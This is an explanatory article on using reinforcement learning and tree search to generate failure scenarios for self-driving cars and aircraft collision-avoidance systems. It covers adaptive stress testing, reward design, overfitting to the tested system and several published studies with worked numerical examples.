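# Generating test scenarios with reinforcement learning, and the risk of overfitting to the tested system

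## What the method is and what its results can show

Scenario-based testing puts an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, into particular situations and records how it responds. Much of this testing happens in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody and engineers can replay them. When the method uses reinforcement learning, a program called the generator chooses the situations. It controls the other cars, the pedestrians, the weather or the sensor noise, and learns by trial and error which choices make the tested system (the "system under test" in many papers) fail.

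A scenario is a starting situation and everything the surroundings do until the test ends. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into the static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the starting conditions of moving things, and their behaviour over time. If a child runs into the road after a ball, the street is part of the static environment, the child's place on the pavement is a starting condition, and the run is the behaviour. The scenario doesn't include the tested car's response, so the same scenario can end in a crash with one driving system and a gentle stop with another.

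A simulator tracks where everything is and advances the scene in small time steps. At each step, it calculates what the car's sensors would report, sends that to the tested system, and uses the steering and braking commands it gets back to update the scene. Testers who want to examine the car's perception need simulated camera images or laser scans, which are hard to make realistic. Those who only want to examine planning can give the planner a list of positions and speeds instead. This takes much less computation, but the test can't reveal faults in the cameras or image recognition.

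### Why random runs find so little

The obvious way to choose scenarios is to draw them at random from the naturalistic distribution, meaning how often each scenario occurs in ordinary operation, which testers estimate from recorded data. Against a crude system this works well enough. Against a mature one it finds almost nothing. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent runs show at least one failure is

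1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, a team needs about 3 million runs, which would take one machine nearly six years at a minute each. Companies run many simulators in parallel, so 3 million runs is feasible, but they would produce only three failures on average.

American traffic produces a little over one death per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive nearly 300 million miles on real roads without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock published a calculation of this kind in 2016, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, credit it with shifting the field from road mileage to scenario tests. Shorter driving records provide little evidence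 about rare dangers. Ding and colleagues point out that in California's figures for 2020, at least five companies had cars that drove more than 10,000 miles without a disengagement (a handover of control to the human driver), but companies usually collect such results in normal driving.

### Reinforcement learning with the roles reversed

Random testing chooses each scenario without using the results of earlier runs, whereas a reinforcement learner can learn from them. If a pedestrian steps out and the car stops with ten centimetres to spare, the learner can try similar scenarios that might end in a collision.

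In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in some environment and receives a number, the reward, that rates how things are going. The state is the description of the present situation that the agent works from. An action is one of the moves open to it, and the policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. Training is a loop: play many episodes with the current policy, add up the reward in each, and adjust the policy so that the actions which led to high totals become more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually the expected value of

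r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number a little below 1, gives early rewards slightly more weight.

The familiar use of reinforcement learning in driving is to train the car, with the traffic as its environment. Testers reverse these roles, so the agent controls the traffic and the car is part of the environment, along with the road and the laws of motion. The car's software stays fixed while the agent learns.

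In a scenario with one pedestrian, each step begins when the generator receives the state, which consists of the positions and speeds of the pedestrian and the car. It then picks an action, such as accelerating the pedestrian towards the kerb. The simulator moves the pedestrian and passes the new sensor readings to the tested system, which decides whether to brake. The clock advances by a tenth of a second, and the generator receives its reward. The episode ends at a collision or when time runs out. If only collisions were rewarded, the generator might receive no reward for hundreds of thousands of episodes and have nothing to learn from, so testers usually reward near misses too.

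Nothing in this loop requires access to the tested system's code. The generator needs only to observe how the car moves, which suits a supplier's sealed product, or a neural network that nobody can read line by line. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, has this form. Ding and colleagues write the aim of such a search compactly. Let x be a scenario, F the tested system, and g a measure of risk such as the collision rate. The search adjusts the settings θ of a distribution of scenarios, p_θ, so as to maximise

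E[g(F(x))], with x drawn from p_θ

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to generate test scenarios. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) selected 16 papers on testing end-to-end driving systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. Eight used constraints or search procedures such as genetic algorithms, four used reinforcement learning, and four used generative models or small adversarial changes to the system's input.

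### Can it fail, in how many ways, and how often?

A tester with a working generator may want to know whether the system can fail, how many different ways it can fail, and how often it will fail in use.

One collision shows that the system can fail, as long as the simulator is accurate and the scenario is physically possible. To count the ways it fails, the tester has to sort the failing runs into failure modes, which are groups of failures that share a cause. She also needs to know her tests' coverage, which is the share of a stated list of requirements, situations or failure modes that they have reached. How often the system will fail in use depends on how often each scenario occurs on the road.

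Suppose a car has two failure modes. It hits pedestrians who emerge from behind a parked van in one run in 100,000, and it hits vehicles that cut in during heavy rain in one run in 10 million. A generator rewarded for collisions happens to find the cut-in early and keeps producing it, returning 500 collisions that are all cut-ins in heavy rain. The team now knows that the car can fail, but has found only one of the two failure modes. The number of collisions depends on how long the generator ran and how well it learned, not on how often the car crashes. After the engineers fix the cut-in failure, the car passes all 500 scenarios, but its failure rate on the road has dropped by only about 1%.

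Knowing how often the car fails would not have revealed the different ways it fails either. A million random runs of the same car would produce about ten failures and a rough estimate of the overall rate, but would have only about a 10% chance of including the cut-in even once. Importance sampling is one way to get from one kind of answer to another. It draws rare scenarios more often than they occur and weights each result down to correct for this, so it works only if the tester knows how rare the scenarios were to begin with.

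A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If scenarios are drawn at random from a distribution that matches real use, n runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A trained generator doesn't draw from that distribution, so its failure-free runs support no such bound. It may have found nothing because training stopped too early, or because the policy settled on near misses that earn a good reward but never become crashes. The failure may also depend on something the generator doesn't control. For example, a generator that moves only pedestrians can't find a crash that happens only when the sun is low. Proving the system safe would take an argument that covers every scenario it can meet, and a search tests only a tiny fraction of them.

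People who rely on scenario tests mostly need to know about variety and frequency. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union "relies heavily" on traffic scenarios. Under the 2022 text, which is still in force with amendments, a vehicle must cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its operating conditions, so the tests need to cover the variety of those scenarios. The text also defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations, and assessing that requires information about frequency.

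In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual test tools are credible. It put entry into force about a month away, but the United Nations (2026) did not circulate draft Regulation No. 185 until 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that a parallel global technical regulation covers countries under a different treaty, including the United States, and that each signatory then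 starts its own national process. The drafts contain few fixed tests. In session records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers will therefore have to argue for themselves what their scenario results show.

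ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during product development, but it covers only limited-access highways. ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough. Zhou and colleagues count it among the standards that formalized scenario-based evaluation.

Completeness remains an open problem for practitioners. Four practitioners at one long-established car maker gave Song and colleagues 12 open questions about testing, half of which concerned what to measure for completeness and how much is enough. Five practitioners then rated the questions. Two tied for the top rating, at 4.4 out of 5: how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete, and how a system's architecture should change the way it is tested. For the architecture question, the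 literature search found the 16 papers already mentioned, all of which generate critical scenarios, but it found only one paper for the completeness question. The evidence comes from a handful of people at one company and a search limited to end-to-end systems, but it suggests that researchers have put far more work into making systems fail than into determining how complete their testing is.

### Overfitting to the tested system

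In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples along with the general pattern, and then does badly on new examples. A generator usually trains against only one tested system. It overfits to that system when its success depends on the system's peculiarities and drops on other systems or versions.

In a hypothetical example, two cars have different braking rules. Car A brakes for a vehicle ahead only after that vehicle has stayed wholly inside A's lane for half a second, a delay a designer might add to avoid braking for brief false detections. Car B brakes for anything that overlaps its path. Both travel at 25 metres per second. The generator trains against A, controlling another car that starts 30 metres ahead and moves at 15 metres per second. After thousands of episodes, it has learned to weave along the edge of the lane so that a wheel touches the marking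 every 0.4 seconds. Each touch restarts A's half-second count, so A never brakes and hits the other car from behind after three seconds.

In the same position, B starts to slow at once. It has 30 metres in which to lose 10 metres per second, so a deceleration of less than 2 metres per second squared is enough, which takes a light press on the brake pedal.

A's crash is a real failure that its engineers should hear about, and the weave shows that A can fail. Using the trained generator for other purposes can be misleading. Suppose it causes 900 crashes in 1,000 episodes with A and none with B. This is not strong evidence that B is safer, because a generator trained against B might have found a quirk of B's that A does not share. Or suppose the engineers shorten A's delay to 0.3 seconds. The old weave would no longer cause crashes, but a slightly quicker one would. Nor is 900 in 1,000 a useful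 estimate of how often A will crash in traffic, since hardly any driver weaves to that rhythm.

The generator can overfit to system A even when the learning algorithm works correctly, because the formula that Ding and colleagues give contains only one system, F, and the generator maximises risk for that system alone. A weakness common to most driving systems and a quirk of A's timer can earn the same reward, so training may end on whichever is easier to find. Ding and colleagues list transferability, the degree to which scenarios found against one system also make another fail, among five open challenges for the field. High transfer does not always make a scenario useful. If a pedestrian appears one metre in front of a moving car, every braking rule fails, so an engineer learns nothing about any of them from the collision.

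## Setting up the search

A generator that controls the traffic can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the centre line at the last moment, but such crashes hardly ever happen on the road. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most probable scenario that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and applies it to prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method is a good example because its users, like anyone setting up such a search, must decide what the generator controls, what it observes, when an episode ends and which algorithm learns.

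### The objective and the simulator

At each time step t the generator chooses a disturbance, x_t, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The testers supply a probability model, p(x_t | s_t), which gives how likely each disturbance is when the simulator is in state s_t. They can build it from recorded data or expert knowledge. The generator then looks for the disturbances that maximise

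p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), such that s_T is in E

where s_T is the final state and E is the set of states that count as failures. In practice, programs add up the logarithms of these terms, which has the same maximum.

Suppose that a pedestrian's change of speed in each step follows a normal distribution centred on zero. One change of three standard deviations lowers the log probability by 4.5, while three changes of one standard deviation in the same direction lower it by 1.5 in total. Her final speed is the same either way, but the three smaller changes are about 20 times as probable. If either would lead to a crash, the smaller changes score higher under the objective.

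With continuous disturbances, the product is a probability density, so it can rank scenarios but doesn't give the chance that any of them will happen. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that the most likely failure gives an upper bound on how likely any other failure is. This bound applies to one path at a time. A million failing paths, each slightly less likely than the best one, could together make failure far more likely than the best path alone. They acknowledge that the search can also settle on a path that is only better than its neighbours, and then the bound doesn't hold even for single paths.

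The generator needs only three functions from the simulator. Initialise resets the simulator to its starting state. Step advances it by one time step with the chosen disturbance, and returns how likely that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. Lee and colleagues' version of Step also returns the miss distance, which is how close the run came to a failure. IsTerminal returns whether the episode is over. A reward computed from these outputs is higher for likely disturbances and includes a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure.

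### What the generator controls

In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk example, a car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, so at constant speed it would arrive in just over three seconds. One pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks towards the road at 1 metre per second. The car's sensors are noisy.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version in detail. At each step, the generator picks six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the components of her acceleration, and four are errors added to the car's measurements of her position and velocity. The generator can make her walk faster, for example, or make the car's reading of her speed too low. The tested system is a simple car-following rule, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. It ignores anyone who hasn't stepped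 off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

A generator that controls more variables can find more kinds of failure, but its search is harder. Controlling two pedestrians over 100 steps requires choosing 1,200 numbers. Each number also needs a probability model, and the "most likely" failure is only as realistic as those models. In the crosswalk study, the modeled pedestrians hold their course on average wherever the car is, whereas many real pedestrians look up and stop.

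Lee and colleagues gave their generator much less control. It chose how pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from the collision-avoidance system. The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. The search therefore couldn't find a near miss that depended on a radar error or on a pilot who ignored the system.

Limits on the generator can also make a fix to the tested system look better than it is. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella trained a car to cause collisions with a tested car behind it on a simulated two-lane highway. When they retrained the tested car against this adversary, its collision rate in testing fell to zero. It had learned to slow to 20 metres per second, the lowest speed the simulator allowed either car. At that speed it could not catch up with a car ahead in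 its lane, because that car could not go any slower. On a real road, the car in front could have braked further.

### What the generator observes

A generator can make better choices if it knows the current state of the scene. In the crosswalk study, a neural-network generator received each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. Some simulators don't expose this information. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the aircraft prototypes as compiled programs. These kept internal memory between calls that testers couldn't read, so they could give different instructions in situations that looked identical from outside.

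Lee and colleagues got around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A simulator computes these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. In the hidden-state version of adaptive stress testing, the learner picks a seed at each step instead of a disturbance, and the simulator uses that seed to draw a disturbance from its probability model. To return to the state that seeds 52, 7 and 310 led to, the learner resets the simulator and replays those seeds in order. The list of seeds identifies the state, so nobody has to read the simulator's memory.

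Replaying a run exactly from its seed requires every random process in the simulator to depend on that seed. If the result also depends on which of two parallel programs finishes first, a replay may go differently. Another drawback is that neighboring seeds, such as 52 and 53, don't produce more similar runs than any other pair, so the learner can't turn a near miss into a collision by adjusting a seed slightly.

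### When an episode ends

The time limit on an episode must be long enough for a failure to develop. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues tried limits of 50, 75 and 100 steps and found that only 100 covered the whole scenario.

The choice of what counts as a failure has a larger effect. Koren and colleagues counted any collision with a pedestrian, and ran three versions of the scenario. In two, they blamed the pedestrian and saw nothing that would help improve the car. In the other, a pedestrian started further back and hardly changed course, and the car hit her because it had ignored her until she reached the road. This suggested that the car should watch for people beyond the kerb. They proposed that future searches count only collisions for which the car is responsible, but someone must first write exact rules of blame for a program to apply.

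A simple rule for ending episodes can sometimes help prevent collisions that the tested car could not avoid. Doreste and colleagues ended each episode as soon as the tested car overtook the adversary. Otherwise, the adversary could have learned to drop back and ram the tested car from behind.

### One iteration of tree search

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the seeds. The root of the tree is the starting state, each branch is a seed, and each node represents the list of seeds that leads to it. Each iteration runs one episode from start to finish.

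It begins with the search stage, in which the algorithm moves down the part of the tree that it has already built. At each node it either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. A new seed is due if the number already tried there is less than kN(s)^α, where N(s) counts the visits to node s. The aircraft study set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85. With these values a node has collected four seeds by its tenth visit, and the algorithm picks one of them. It takes the seed x with the highest value of

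Q(s, x) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, x))

where Q(s, x) is the average total reward that followed when the algorithm played x at this node, and N(s, x) is how often it has done so. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few tries, and c sets its size. Suppose one seed has averaged −60 over five tries, and another scored −90 on its only try. With c at 100, as in the aircraft study, their values are about 8 and 62. The algorithm plays the less familiar seed, even though its one result was worse.

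Eventually the path reaches a list of seeds that is not in the tree. In the expansion stage, the algorithm adds this list as a new node. It then performs a rollout, choosing random seeds until the episode ends. Random seeds produce disturbances at the rates given by the probability model, so a rollout is an ordinary random simulation that starts where the search stage ended.

The algorithm then updates the averages for the seeds it chose inside the tree. It also keeps a record of the best episode so far, because the tree doesn't store the rollouts, where the best episodes usually end. When the search stops, it returns the seeds of that best episode, which engineers can replay to watch the failure.

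### The search on ACAS X prototypes

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system designed to replace TCAS on large aircraft. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes as members of the validation team. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

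For encounters between two aircraft, the team drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model of American airspace built from radar records. It ran 2,000 iterations of tree search on each and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. For encounters between three aircraft, the team placed the aircraft on a circle, flying towards the centre, and ran 1,000 iterations on each of 100 starting situations. It found 25 near mid-air collisions.

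These figures are not failure rates, because the team chose starting situations that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the search then looked for pilot behaviour that would cause one. By comparison, in nearly 6 million simulated encounters from the same airspace model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about one in 5,700. The other 82 two-aircraft searches also do not show that those situations were safe.

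The researchers sorted the failures by hand. Several of the two-aircraft cases depended on timing. A pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in one example the two aircraft crossed in altitude during this delay. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal of the instruction came too late. In other cases an aircraft turned or descended unusually fast, accelerated suddenly towards the other one, or flew against its instruction before obeying it. Most failures combined several of these factors.

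The three-aircraft search found a weakness in the logic of ACAS X itself. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, all of them could receive conflicting messages and be instructed to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

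The researchers thought many of the other failures would be extremely rare in real flight. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are probably even rarer in reality than in the model.

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling. Both methods ran on the same laptop for the same amount of time, which is fair because tree search does extra calculations between simulations. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits. The search was therefore worth its extra computation on this problem. The study didn't include other guided methods, so we can't conclude that tree search is better than them.

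### Tree search or a neural network

The crosswalk study, which Koren and colleagues first presented in 2018, compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to represent the policy. The network received the state and produced the centre of a bell curve, from which the program drew the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors. The table gives the number of calls to the Step function and the score of the best path, where a score closer to zero means a more likely collision. For tree search, the calls per run are the published totals divided by 100, because the researchers had multiplied the average of 100 runs by 100.

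| Starting situation | Tree search, published calls | Tree search, calls per run | Network, calls | Tree search, score | Network, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

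Koren and colleagues state that the network needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did. Their figures support this for two of the situations, but in the middle row the network needed about 43%. They multiplied the tree search counts by 100 to reflect how many runs a tester needs to have confidence in the result, and the paper mentions no such adjustment for the network. Without that multiplication, tree search found its first collision in the middle row with far fewer calls than the network used. In the other two rows, the network still needed fewer calls, by a factor of about 6 with one pedestrian and 16 with two.

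The evidence on the quality of the paths is stronger, since the network found a more likely collision every time. This was partly because tree search couldn't set the sensor errors to exactly zero, and many tiny errors added up over 100 steps. When the researchers removed these errors from the calculation, the tree-search scores improved to −71, −15 and −104, still worse than the network's. With two pedestrians, one seed also determined the movements of both, so the search couldn't adjust one pedestrian's movements without changing the other's.

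These results come from one simple car on an otherwise empty road, so they don't establish that neural networks are better in general, but they are consistent with how the two methods work. A network can learn that similar situations call for similar actions, which helps when the tester can read the simulator's state and the actions vary smoothly. Tree search over seeds works even when the tester can't see inside the simulator, but each tree applies to only one starting situation.

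The type of action also affects the choice of learning algorithm. Doreste and colleagues gave their adversary five manoeuvres and used a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each and picks the one with the highest value. Dense reinforcement learning handles long drives in which little happens by training the generator only on the safety-critical moments.

### One central controller or separate agents

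One policy can control all the road users in a scenario, or each can have its own. Doreste and colleagues argued in 2024 that central control can produce unrealistic behaviour. Real drivers act independently and see only part of the scene. A central controller can make two cars close in on the tested car from opposite sides at the same moment, even if neither driver has seen the other.

Separate agents also have fewer actions to choose from. If six cars each have five possible manoeuvres, a central controller that picks one joint action per step chooses from 15,625 combinations, while each separate agent chooses from five. But some failures happen only when two road users make a particular combination of moves, and a central controller can search for these directly. Training separate agents at the same time also makes learning harder, because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the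 others learn.

The experiment by Doreste and colleagues provides no evidence about central control, because they trained only one adversarial car, and with one car the two arrangements are the same. The trained car caused a collision in 95% of episodes, compared with 39% for a car that chose its manoeuvres at random. The adversary started only half a metre to two metres ahead of the tested car, which helps to explain why random manoeuvres caused so many collisions. The comparison shows that the training worked, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

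Until someone compares central control and separate agents directly, the choice between them depends on the purpose of the test. Central control suits a team that wants to know whether any combination of movements can make the system fail. Separate agents are better if the movements have to resemble those of independent drivers, provided that each agent sees only what its driver could see.

### When another method suits better

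Reinforcement learning is useful when the generator has to react to what the tested system does. If the tester fixes the whole scenario before the run begins, as with the shape of a road, the generator has no chance to react, and evolutionary search is often simpler. It runs a population of scenarios and keeps the ones that come closest to causing a failure, then combines and alters these to produce the next generation.

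Most of the time goes to the simulator, which can take minutes to run a single scenario. To waste less of it, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, used reinforcement learning to generate some of the first scenarios in an evolutionary search. In their tool, RIGAA, an agent builds a road one segment at a time. It chooses whether each segment is straight or turns left or right, and then its length or angle. The agent trained with a surrogate instead of the full simulator. The surrogate is a few equations of motion that estimate how far a car would stray from the road. The trained agent then produced 40% of the first generation, and the rest was generated randomly. Evolutionary search continued from there in the full simulator.

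In two hours of testing a simulated car's lane keeping, RIGAA found 25.7 failures on average. AmbieGen, which runs the same evolutionary search from a random first generation, found 20.6, and another tool called Frenetic found 14.0. The comparison with AmbieGen is more informative because the two tools differ only in how they start. Starting with the agent's roads led to 24.6% more failures, with no significant difference in how varied the failures were. The two hours exclude the agent's training, which took 2.5 million steps on the surrogate, though a team can reuse the trained agent. Humeniuk and colleagues also varied the share of agent-made roads from 20% to 100%, scoring the roads with the surrogate, and found negligible differences.

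Evolutionary search has difficulty with dense traffic. On one map in the driving simulator CARLA, there are about 2.5 quadrillion ways to place the tested car and five others, even before choosing their speeds or adding pedestrians. The starting positions that lead to failures form separate clusters, and evolutionary search tends to converge on a few of them. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a particle method, in which each particle is a possible starting state for a road user. A model trained on earlier runs predicts how dangerous each state is. The algorithm moves the particles towards greater danger while pushing them apart, so that they spread over several clusters. A reinforcement-learning tester can then control the traffic from these starting states during the run. The paper reports up to 27.68% more safety violations than the methods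 it was compared with, and 9.6% more varied scenarios. The tests covered Apollo and Autoware, two industry-grade driving systems, and one end-to-end system.

Language models can also supply starting scenarios. A tester can give one a crash report and ask for a scenario file that recreates the crash, without first running thousands of episodes against the tested system. This suits a team that can already describe what it wants to test. The model may misplace a car or leave out a detail, so someone has to check the file. The file also doesn't include how often the scenario occurs, so a tester who needs the most probable failure still has to supply a probability model and run a search.

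Proving that a system cannot fail requires formal verification, which checks every possible path through a mathematical model. Lee and colleagues note that such methods scale poorly to large systems, so engineers usually apply them to simplified models or to parts of a system.

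## Rewarding failures

A generator learns to produce whatever earns the most reward, so the reward has to describe the failures that testers want. A reward for collisions alone gives the generator too little to learn from, and it scores an improbable collision as highly as an ordinary one. Most reward formulas therefore have three parts: a bonus for the failure, a measure of how close the run came to one, and a term that keeps the scenario probable or valid.

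### The adaptive stress testing reward

In the version that Lee and colleagues give, the generator receives:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is how likely the disturbance x was in state s

Testers choose how to measure the miss distance. If they have no suitable measure, they can use a large fixed penalty, but the search may then take much longer because the penalty is the same for a near miss and a wide one.

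The logarithms are there because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the probability of a whole scenario is a product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A larger probability has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable. This holds only if γ, the factor that discounts later rewards, equals 1. With γ at 0.95, the penalty for an unlikely disturbance at step 20 would be only 38% of the penalty for the same disturbance at step 1, and the generator would learn to delay unlikely events.

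R_E is the same for every failure, so the search receives as much for a scraped bumper as for a fatal crash. Once it has found a failure, it can increase its total reward only by finding a more probable one.

### A worked example

Suppose a run lasts ten steps and R_E is 0. At each step, a pedestrian keeps walking (probability 0.9), changes pace (0.09) or lunges sideways (0.01). The table uses natural logarithms.

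| Run | Sum of log probabilities | Final reward | Total | Total with a penalty of 100 for not failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after one lunge and nine ordinary steps | −5.55 | 0 | −5.55 | −5.55 |
| Crash after three changes of pace and seven ordinary steps | −7.96 | 0 | −7.96 | −7.96 |
| Ten ordinary steps, missing by 2 metres | −1.05 | −2 | −3.05 | −103.05 |

The reward ranks the two crashes correctly. The crash with one lunge has a probability of about 0.39%, 11 times that of the crash with three changes of pace. But the run without a crash has the highest total, so a generator trained on this reward would learn to make the pedestrian walk normally. A further penalty of 100 for runs that don't end in a crash puts both crashes ahead.

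Lee and colleagues note that the difference between R_E and −d has to be large enough for the learner to put finding any failure ahead of finding a probable one. In this example, the least probable crash, ten lunges, scores −46.05, while a run of ordinary steps that only just misses scores −1.05 before the penalty. Any penalty above 45 therefore ranks every crash ahead of every miss. This threshold grows with the length of the run. With 100 steps it would be about 450, so a penalty of 100 would no longer rank the least probable crashes ahead of every miss.

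Without the penalty, even the unit of distance can change which run scores higher. The two-metre miss is 6.6 feet, so measuring it in feet lowers the ordinary run's total to −7.6, below that of the crash with one lunge.

Koren and colleagues give runs that end without a collision a large fixed penalty, plus an optional one based on distance. In their crosswalk example, the penalty is 100,000 points plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. The signs in their formula don't match those in their examples, but it is clear from their explanation that both amounts are penalties.

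Continuous disturbances cause a further difficulty because their probabilities are densities, which can be greater than 1 and so have positive logarithms. For example, if a disturbance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a value equal to the mean adds about 1.4 points per step, so the generator can increase its reward by making the run longer. One way to prevent this is to penalize each disturbance by its distance from the mean. In the crosswalk example, Koren and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. However, this penalty doesn't rank scenarios by probability. It subtracts 3 points both for one disturbance of three standard deviations and for three disturbances of one standard deviation each, although the three smaller disturbances are far more probable. Using half the squared distance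 instead would match the log probabilities.

All these formulas reward finding a single probable failure. Estimating how often a system fails requires a different reward, based on the variance of the estimate.

### Distance, time to collision and jerk

Distance is the simplest measure of how close a car is to a collision, but it ignores speed. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a lorry that has stopped 60 metres ahead, while another car keeps pace with it 2 metres away in the next lane. By distance, the neighbouring car is the greater danger. Time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it closes, gives 3 seconds for the lorry and no collision for the neighbouring car.

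Time to collision also misses some dangerous situations. If a car follows 5 metres behind another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the follower would barely have time to react if the car in front braked. A smaller gap doesn't always lead to a crash, either. In one left-turn test, a generator got closer to the tested car without causing collisions.

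Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, compared three rewards on the driving system Apollo. Their generator chooses among 142 changes to the surroundings, such as adding a pedestrian who crosses the road, and the simulation then runs for three seconds. Weather records from San Francisco determine the rain and fog, so the generator can't produce impossible weather. Apart from a step that rescales each measurement, the rewards are:

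- **Time to collision:** −ln(time / 7 seconds) if the time is 7 seconds or less, and −1 otherwise
- **Distance:** −ln(distance / 10 metres) if the distance is 10 metres or less, and −1 otherwise
- **Jerk:** e^(jerk / 5 m/s³) − 1 if the jerk is at least 5 m/s³, and −1 otherwise

The first formula gives about 0.7 for a time to collision of 3.5 seconds and 2.3 for 0.7 seconds, so the reward rises steeply as a collision gets closer. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. It measures comfort more than danger, since a sudden stop that prevents a collision also produces a lot of jerk.

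Lu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each reward in each of four weather conditions. They ran each generator 20 times on each of four roads, for 320 runs per reward. They compared the generators with random changes and with a greedy method, which tries every possible change, rewinds the simulation after each, and keeps the change with the highest immediate reward.

The table shows the chance that a run by the trained generator has a higher value than a run by the other method, counting ties as half. A chance of 0.5 means no difference. Chances above 0.5 favour the trained generator for collisions, while chances below 0.5 favour it for the time until a collision.

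| Reward | Collisions, against random | Collisions, against greedy | Time until collision, against random | Time until collision, against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.784 | 0.834 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Distance | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.176 | 0.162 |
| Jerk | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.274 | 0.279 |

All three trained generators did better than both other methods. Their runs stopped at the first collision. If the random runs did too, a value of 0.784 means that the share of runs with a collision was 57 percentage points higher for the trained generator than for the random runs. The corresponding differences are 59 points for distance and 42 for jerk.

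Lu and colleagues recommend time to collision as the best reward overall. The table supports choosing it over jerk, but doesn't show a clear advantage over distance. Each reward was also compared with its own set of random runs, so small differences between the rows could come from those runs.

The greedy method did no better than random changes at causing collisions, whichever reward it used. Picking the change that looks most dangerous over the next three seconds apparently doesn't help much. The trained generators could learn to choose changes that led to a collision several steps later.

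### Violating a formal requirement

Distance and time to collision are useful measures when the failure is a crash, but testers may also care about other requirements, such as stopping at a red light. They can write a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always or at some point during a run. A program calculates a number called the robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For the requirement "the gap always stays above 5 metres", the robustness is the smallest gap minus 5, so it is +2 if the smallest gap is 7 metres and −2 if it is 3. Searching for runs that violate such a requirement is called falsification.

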